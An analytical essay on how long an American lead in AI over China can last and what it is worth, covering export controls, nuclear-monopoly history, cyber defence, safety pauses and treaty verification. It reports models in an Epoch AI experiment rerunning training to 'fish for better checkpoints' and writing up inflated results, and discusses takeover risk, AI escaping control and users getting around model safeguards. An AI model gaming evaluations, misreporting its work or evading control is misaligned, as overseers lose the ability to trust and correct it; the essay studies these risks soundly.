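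The success rates on these tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast, but they don't measure the speed of research. OpenAI was also judging its own product. If agents did 46 per cent of all the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, since people have to choose the tasks and check the results.

Another clue comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, prior to the training that turns it into an assistant. In November, Pachocki published this loss for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for the research group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about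 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

There may be a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed its problems. Its next models could benefit all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from chips it had not been able to use well before. gw thinks anyone who claims a bigger change should first rule this out. A backlog of this kind would produce a single sharp drop in loss, while AI that keeps improving its own research would make the loss curve increasingly steep. Ten months of data from one company is not enough to tell which is happening.

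OpenAI's loss broke its trend, but two broader measures of capability, Epoch's index and METR's own, did not. On 5 December METR researchers suggested that this might be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. On 4 December Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also falls over time, but Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stresses that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

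The trend on Epoch's index has sped up before, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. In a late-2026 entry on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), its pseudonymous writer notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one doubling, which would fit Anthropic adopting the same training methods later. Many people credit coding agents with the second jump, but if agents had added a new boost on top of the old one, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did originally.

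Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from an earlier METR report on Anthropic that AI is already speeding up research much more than he had expected, and he now expects full automation sooner. He is less sure what would follow. Better models supply more research labour, which produces better models, but with a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if each round of improvement makes the next one come faster.

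Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch judged the results against a recent method devised by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

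Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took. It seems to have done this by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better than they were, so a researcher would have had to check everything.

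GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate run, but none of the three matched the original result. The models therefore had trouble both finding research ideas and carrying them out. On more ordinary work, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees.

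OpenAI's figures and Epoch's are compatible because the agents did different work. OpenAI's agents worked on pieces of a project that a researcher had already planned, while Epoch's had to decide what to try and notice when it was failing. One failed project is also weak evidence about what AI will be able to do next year, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant skills are becoming harder to measure. AI is probably already speeding up research, but there is no good evidence yet that it can sustain the acceleration by itself.

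A stronger effect might not favour the leader, because followers can use its models too. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models for their own research. If both sides have similar models, both speed up. The leader gains an advantage only from models it keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in early 2026.

### Withholding models and methods

A company can keep its best model in-house for longer, publish less about how it works, or refuse some customers. Any of these should slow diffusion, but each also reduces sales, which leading companies need to pay for chips. Customers may also go elsewhere, and another American company may have good commercial reasons to give away what the first withholds. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recounts how Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted good open models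 they could control themselves and worried about long-term dependence on China. Amazon responded by releasing the weights of Ergo.

Governments can restrict the export of advanced models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gave 18 close allies better terms than other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect, but left in place the law behind it, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

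On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied that law to two AI models already in use. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States. The department had reportedly learned of a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

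The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers who saw the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Until then, the American authorities had not generally treated a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export.

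Because Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, the order did the most harm in other countries. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual right to compensation. At first the order made no exception for allies, and the government published no criteria for the order. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight.

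Woodward and Rogoyski are most concerned about cyber defence. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner, so a country without access to the best models may face AI-assisted attacks with weaker tools. Its obvious fallback is an open-weight model, but Kimi K3, one such model, did far worse than the best closed models in British and American government tests in July. On 41 attack-writing tasks, the best closed models gained full control an average of 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, the strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it once. These tests measured attack, with the closed models' safeguards turned off, but a defender looking for the same flaws would probably also get worse results from Kimi K3.

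Few countries can build a leading model. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute used to develop and run such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with their neighbours. The reserve could become outdated because most of the best open models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop companies from publishing new ones. It could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, but those would fall steadily further behind newer models.

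Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments paid for their own system, Galileo, even though they had been American allies for decades. A European government choosing an AI supplier can now reason the same way. If it chooses a Chinese model or funds a local one, American companies lose revenue and China may gain customers, the opposite of what the controls are meant to achieve. Analysts at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite, warned in July that improvised controls on models could help China.

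Secrecy about methods does less diplomatic damage, because foreign customers can still use the product. It also fits Gan's model better as a way to slow diffusion. But it doesn't stop a follower from learning from an AI model's answers, and it also slows the leader's side if American laboratories can no longer learn from one another.

### Anthropic's claim of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, a month before the order, made the boldest claim about how long the lead could last. It argued that if the United States and its allies acted quickly, it might be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities". In its favourable scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world. Anthropic estimated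 the lead at the time to be "at least several months".

The claim depends on policies that did not yet exist. Governments would have to stop chip smuggling, prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance. They would also have to punish distillation and help American companies detect it. Anthropic also wanted Washington to promote American AI abroad so that other countries would not come to rely on Chinese systems, but the June order worked against that aim.

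Anthropic cites one study in which the United States, with stricter controls, would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Under the compute-ratio formula, that gives a lead of 14 months at an effective growth rate of 7.5 times a year, but only nine months at the faster rate implied by Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress. Even at the slower rate, a 24-month lead would require about 56 times as much compute. The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the controls work very well, but the upper end would require a much larger advantage than the one it cites.

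Gan's formula gives the claim less support. With the numbers in the example, diffusion would have to fall by half to produce a 12-month lag and by three-quarters to produce a 24-month lag. The lag would also grow slowly, reaching only about 16 months two years after governments and companies cut diffusion by three-quarters. Stopping all of the follower's own research without reducing diffusion would never raise the lag above seven and a half months.

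Beren doubts that losing distillation would matter much, and James Lewis objects to chip controls. Both points count against the plan. On chips, Anthropic replies that Chinese executives themselves name the shortage of compute as a chief constraint. But those executives have a reason to say so, since they want to buy more chips.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the plan, since in its favourable scenario Chinese companies win hardly any customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect more generally that some of the AI companies' warnings about dangerous models help them raise money. But Anthropic gives up revenue by not selling in China, and it supported chip controls well before it published the essay. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the figures, which support a longer lead than today's but don't support a two-year lead.

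Part of the programme is now in force. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad closes much of one gap that Anthropic complained about. If rented American chips have been keeping Chinese laboratories close behind American ones, their lag should start to grow during 2027, once they release models trained under the new limits.

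## What a lead of months or years is worth

A lead is worth only what its holder can finish before the follower catches up. If the leader has a capability to itself for L months and uses it for a job that takes c months, it has the result to itself for L − c months. A programmer may fix a software flaw in a day, so a six-month lead is ample for that work. A new fleet of bombers takes years to build, so the same lead is useless unless the bombers keep their value after the follower catches up.

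People who want the United States to stay ahead in AI have proposed using the time gained to dominate rivals, repair defences, make AI safer, or win markets and set standards.

### A decisive strategic advantage

The most ambitious of these aims goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority, technological and otherwise, to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom thought the chance of getting one depended on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, a project a few months ahead would finish the transition before any other project began it. If it took decades, several projects would advance together. If it took months or years, either outcome was possible.

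Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991. That superiority came from a lead of a couple of decades in weapons that were already built and in the hands of trained troops. His claim therefore requires AI to compress decades of military development, including manufacturing, into a year or two.

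Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the lead needed for domination may be very large. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival that feared defeat could also steal the leader's model weights, sabotage its data centres or attack them with missiles. Against a nuclear power, the leader would also need a way to neutralise its rival's arsenal, which a better model doesn't provide by itself.

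### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. This monopoly lasted several times longer than any recent American lead in AI, and some Americans proposed using it to gain lasting control.

One proposal was to use or threaten force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

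In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, formally proposed that the United Nations create an authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity in the world. Violators would face punishment that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan never took effect.

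President Truman did not use the American atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union or issue an ultimatum. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, he sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift defeated the blockade, which lasted until May 1949. The monopoly probably made American leaders more willing to cut their army and promise to defend Western Europe, but it did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 or Soviet scientists from building a bomb.

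Part of the reason is that the United States had few atomic bombs in the first years of its monopoly. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A 1949 war plan called for dropping 133 on 70 Soviet cities, a number the stockpile passed only in the last year or so of the 49-month monopoly. A committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

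Truman could perhaps have gained more by threatening the Soviet Union with war, but he would have had to be willing to kill millions of citizens of a recent ally. Soviet troops could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

The United States kept its lead in nuclear weapons after it lost its monopoly. In 1960 it had around 18,600 and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. But the smaller Soviet force could already do terrible damage, so the American lead did not let Washington dictate to Moscow.

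### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The nuclear case is a good guide to the politics of a lead. The leading country may be unwilling to do what it would take to dominate, a rival that knows a technology works will pursue it, and neither side wants to disarm first.

The nuclear case is a worse guide to the technology. A trained model can run as thousands of copies at once, so an AI leader would not need three years to build a stockpile, though it would need chips. AI may also help build better AI, whereas a bomb is no help in designing the next one. A short lead could therefore be more useful in AI than in nuclear weapons.

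Other differences make a lead in AI less useful. Companies sell AI to millions of customers, and followers can learn from the answers it gives. Factories and hospitals want AI for ordinary work, so a government that kept it in a few guarded sites would lose most of the benefit. An AI system might also escape its owner's control, and then the country that built it would not have the advantage.

### Repairing defences first

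Cybersecurity is the clearest case where a few months can matter, because the leader can find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos Preview model to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system.

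The defenders' head start over the public lasted about two months, until the release of Fable 5, whose safeguards users could reportedly get around. Their head start over open-weight models, which anyone can run without safeguards, is longer. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that these models lag four to seven months behind in hacking skills.

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the owners of affected machines install the fix. If they repair a share p of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, the share still exposed after t months is

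V = (1 − p)^t

If 10 per cent of the systems still exposed are repaired each month, 59 per cent of the original total remain exposed after five months and 31 per cent after 11. At 30 per cent a month, only 17 per cent remain exposed after five months. Under these assumptions, tripling the speed of repair reduces exposure more than doubling the lead does. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

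A repaired system keeps its value after the lead has gone, unlike military dominance. A government that uses its lead to repair systems also has reason to share the model with its allies, since attackers can reach one country's networks through another's.

### Spending the lead on safety

A leader can also slow down and use the time to make its systems safer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

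*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project that August, gives a worked example of how the time might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It puts the chance of an irreversible takeover at 75 per cent if developers advance to superhuman AI at full speed, in 18 months. If regulators capped the risk each company could take, the paper puts the chance at about 40 per cent, with the United States still ahead of China. Both percentages are judgements made for the sake of the example.

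In Gan's model, which uses these judgements, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader pauses for the full 12 months it has before the follower catches up, and does safety research meanwhile, the chance falls to 29 per cent. But this assumes that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other. If the follower carries on regardless, the pause lowers the chance only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent. The chance falls to 47 per cent if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader concerned about a rival's unsafe AI therefore has a strong reason to give its safety research away.

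The timing of a slowdown matters too. AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the danger is greatest and the AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, this increases the risk if the follower keeps racing. A monthly cap on risk raises the chance of catastrophe to 97 per cent, because the leader slows most just when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. Limiting research to 5 per cent of compute throughout, with 25 per cent reserved for safety, lowers the chance to 41 per cent.

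### Trading the lead for an agreement

A leader might do better to offer its lead in exchange for restraint on both sides, as Baruch did. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends such a bargain, called Plan A, but does not predict it. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

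Each country would regulate its own companies, and inspectors from both would count chips and audit data centres. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in data centres large enough to declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Each side would hold switches that could destroy the other's new chips, to discourage either from breaking the deal. The two countries might also put some data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

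A lead helps with such an agreement because it gives the leader time to respond to cheating. If inspectors would detect a secret project m times a month on average, the chance that it stays hidden for w months is

H = e^(−mw)

If m is 0.1, a project that needs 12 months to catch up has a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden. If it needs only six months, the chance is 55 per cent, and inspections would have to be twice as effective to bring it back to 30 per cent. Because both countries keep adding chips during a pause, a cheat needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Requiring both sides to do safety research extends this to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32, but Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but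 any long pause would face the same problem.

Better algorithms could also make inspections less useful. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader warned that researchers might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if both governments had such a method, each could run it in secret. Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms, but ideas are much harder to monitor than chips.

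*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a stricter treaty that would also ban dangerous research, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Plan A rejects a permanent halt because, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, any pause would probably collapse eventually, and the race might then resume in worse conditions.

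### Markets and standards

The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, quoted by Lawfare, makes the commercial case for a lead most directly. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits.

An early lead in a market lasts if customers would have to rebuild their own work to switch to a rival. The best example in AI is Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, which Chinese developers still struggle to replace. Models are easier to replace, since many programs can switch from one to another with modest changes. A customer who spends $10,000 a month on a model and switches to one that costs 40 per cent less would recover a $20,000 switching cost in five months.

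A company that is six months ahead can still earn a great deal by always having the best model, and it can spend the money on the next one. But to lock customers in, it has to become part of their software, data and habits, which usually takes longer than six months. It also has to be reliable. In June 2026, a US government order damaged Anthropic's reputation for reliability by cutting off foreign users of its best models.

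### Abiri's argument about deregulation

If a lead brings only temporary benefits, governments should be careful about what they give up for it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief depends on three premises: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that rules slow companies enough to matter, and that getting ahead adds more to security than hasty deployment takes away.

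Abiri thinks all three are false, and he cites rapid convergence as evidence against the "durable lead assumption". In Arena's ratings, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China. Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, open publication, leaks and researchers changing jobs.

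Several of these figures are out of date. They end in early 2025, when the gap was about as small as it has ever been. By then, leading models scored too close to the maximum on MMLU for it to distinguish them well, and percentages on Arena's scale mean little. Abiri also compares DeepSeek's cost of $6 million with about $100 million for American competitors, but adds that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.

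The bigger problem is that a lead can last even if every advantage is temporary. American companies have stayed several months ahead for years by introducing new capabilities as Chinese companies matched the old ones. Abiri's evidence shows that the United States cannot keep any one capability to itself for long, but not that it will lose its lead.

Abiri has better grounds for his doubts about how much regulation would set back the leader. He notes that China has its own rules, which delayed Baidu's ERNIE chatbot by about six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the main safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If that means 2 per cent of the leader's compute, the compute-ratio formula, with effective compute growing 7.5 times a year, implies that the lead would shrink by less than four days. Even reserving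 a quarter of all compute for safety would shorten it by less than two months. A rule that makes companies wait for approval could shorten it far more, as Baidu's case shows, so the effect of regulation depends heavily on how the rules are designed.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further than Abiri and argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if it wins. A country is racing, in their sense, when the goal of reaching AGI first drives most of its decisions about AI. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. They list five largely independent dangers: AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical safety research mainly addresses takeover. The other dangers also require laws, treaties and institutions, and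 a race leaves too little time to develop them.

Racing also makes safety research less effective. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. And testing is of little use if a company learns that a model is dangerous but feels unable to stop.

They set out the choice as a game and correct the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, to account for the dangers of a race and the doubts about a decisive advantage. The table shows one country's payoff before and after these two corrections.

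| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper says that its corrections end this dominance, but that is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is now as good as holding back if the rival holds back and still better if the rival races.

Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability r if the country races and h if it holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2r on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3h, so holding back is better if

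h < 2r/3

A country that expects a 90 per cent chance of a rival racing against it should hold back only if doing so would bring that chance below 60 per cent. This threshold is illustrative, because only the order of the paper's payoffs matters. It still shows why the paper emphasises verification and enforcement, which could change the rival's choice more reliably than a good example would.

In 2025 they saw little sign that China was racing to AGI, and feared that American talk of a race would start one. That talk has continued. According to Lawfare, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

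### A short lead at the right moment

The best answer to both papers is that a lead of a few months could matter enormously if it comes at the right time. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lag that now separates two similar models could separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress to superhuman ability takes three months, so a six-month lead would last longer than that entire half.

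Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no country would have the advantage. This is a strong objection to racing through the decisive period, but a weaker objection to being ahead when it starts, because a leader could use those months for safety, a choice that a country behind would not have.

Nobody knows when, or whether, the decisive period will come, so a government that wants to be ahead for it has to stay ahead all the time. It also has to decide how much of its lead to use for safety now and how much to keep for later. Compounding progress would make a month of lead more valuable later, but only if the leader is prepared to slow down when the pressure to continue is greatest.

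### Invention and adoption

If AI spreads more like electricity than like a weapon, having the best model in a given month may matter much less to a country than using the models it has widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that earlier general-purpose technologies shifted the balance of power towards the countries that used them most widely. Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States gained more from spreading machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. Japan overtook American firms in several branches of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to wider use. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to a large supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to new work.

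Such changes are slow. The first American central power station opened in 1882, but electric motors did not provide half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked before they got the full benefit.

Wider adoption can outweigh a lead, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose models become 50 per cent more useful each year. A six-month lead then makes the leader's models 22 per cent more useful than the follower's. If 20 per cent of the leader's firms use AI well and 30 per cent of the follower's do, the follower still gets 22 per cent more total benefit from an economy of the same size.

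In August 2025 China's government set targets for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Free open-weight models should help China meet them. But Ding has found that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, and American businesses have long been heavier users of cloud computing and other software that AI builds on.

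A shortage of compute also limits the use of AI more than it delays new models. A follower with a tenth of the compute trails by perhaps 14 months in training, but it can serve only about a tenth as many users with models of the same size. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) therefore argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, which lets the United States run more AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. On this view, the United States could give up some of its lead in models and still get more work out of AI than China, as long as its chip controls held and its companies and public services used the chips.

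Ding's evidence comes from technologies that could not improve themselves, and it concerns economic power over decades. It is of little use for judging a crisis that lasts a few months. In such a crisis, a government would still want the better model, especially in fields such as hacking where it can use the model immediately.
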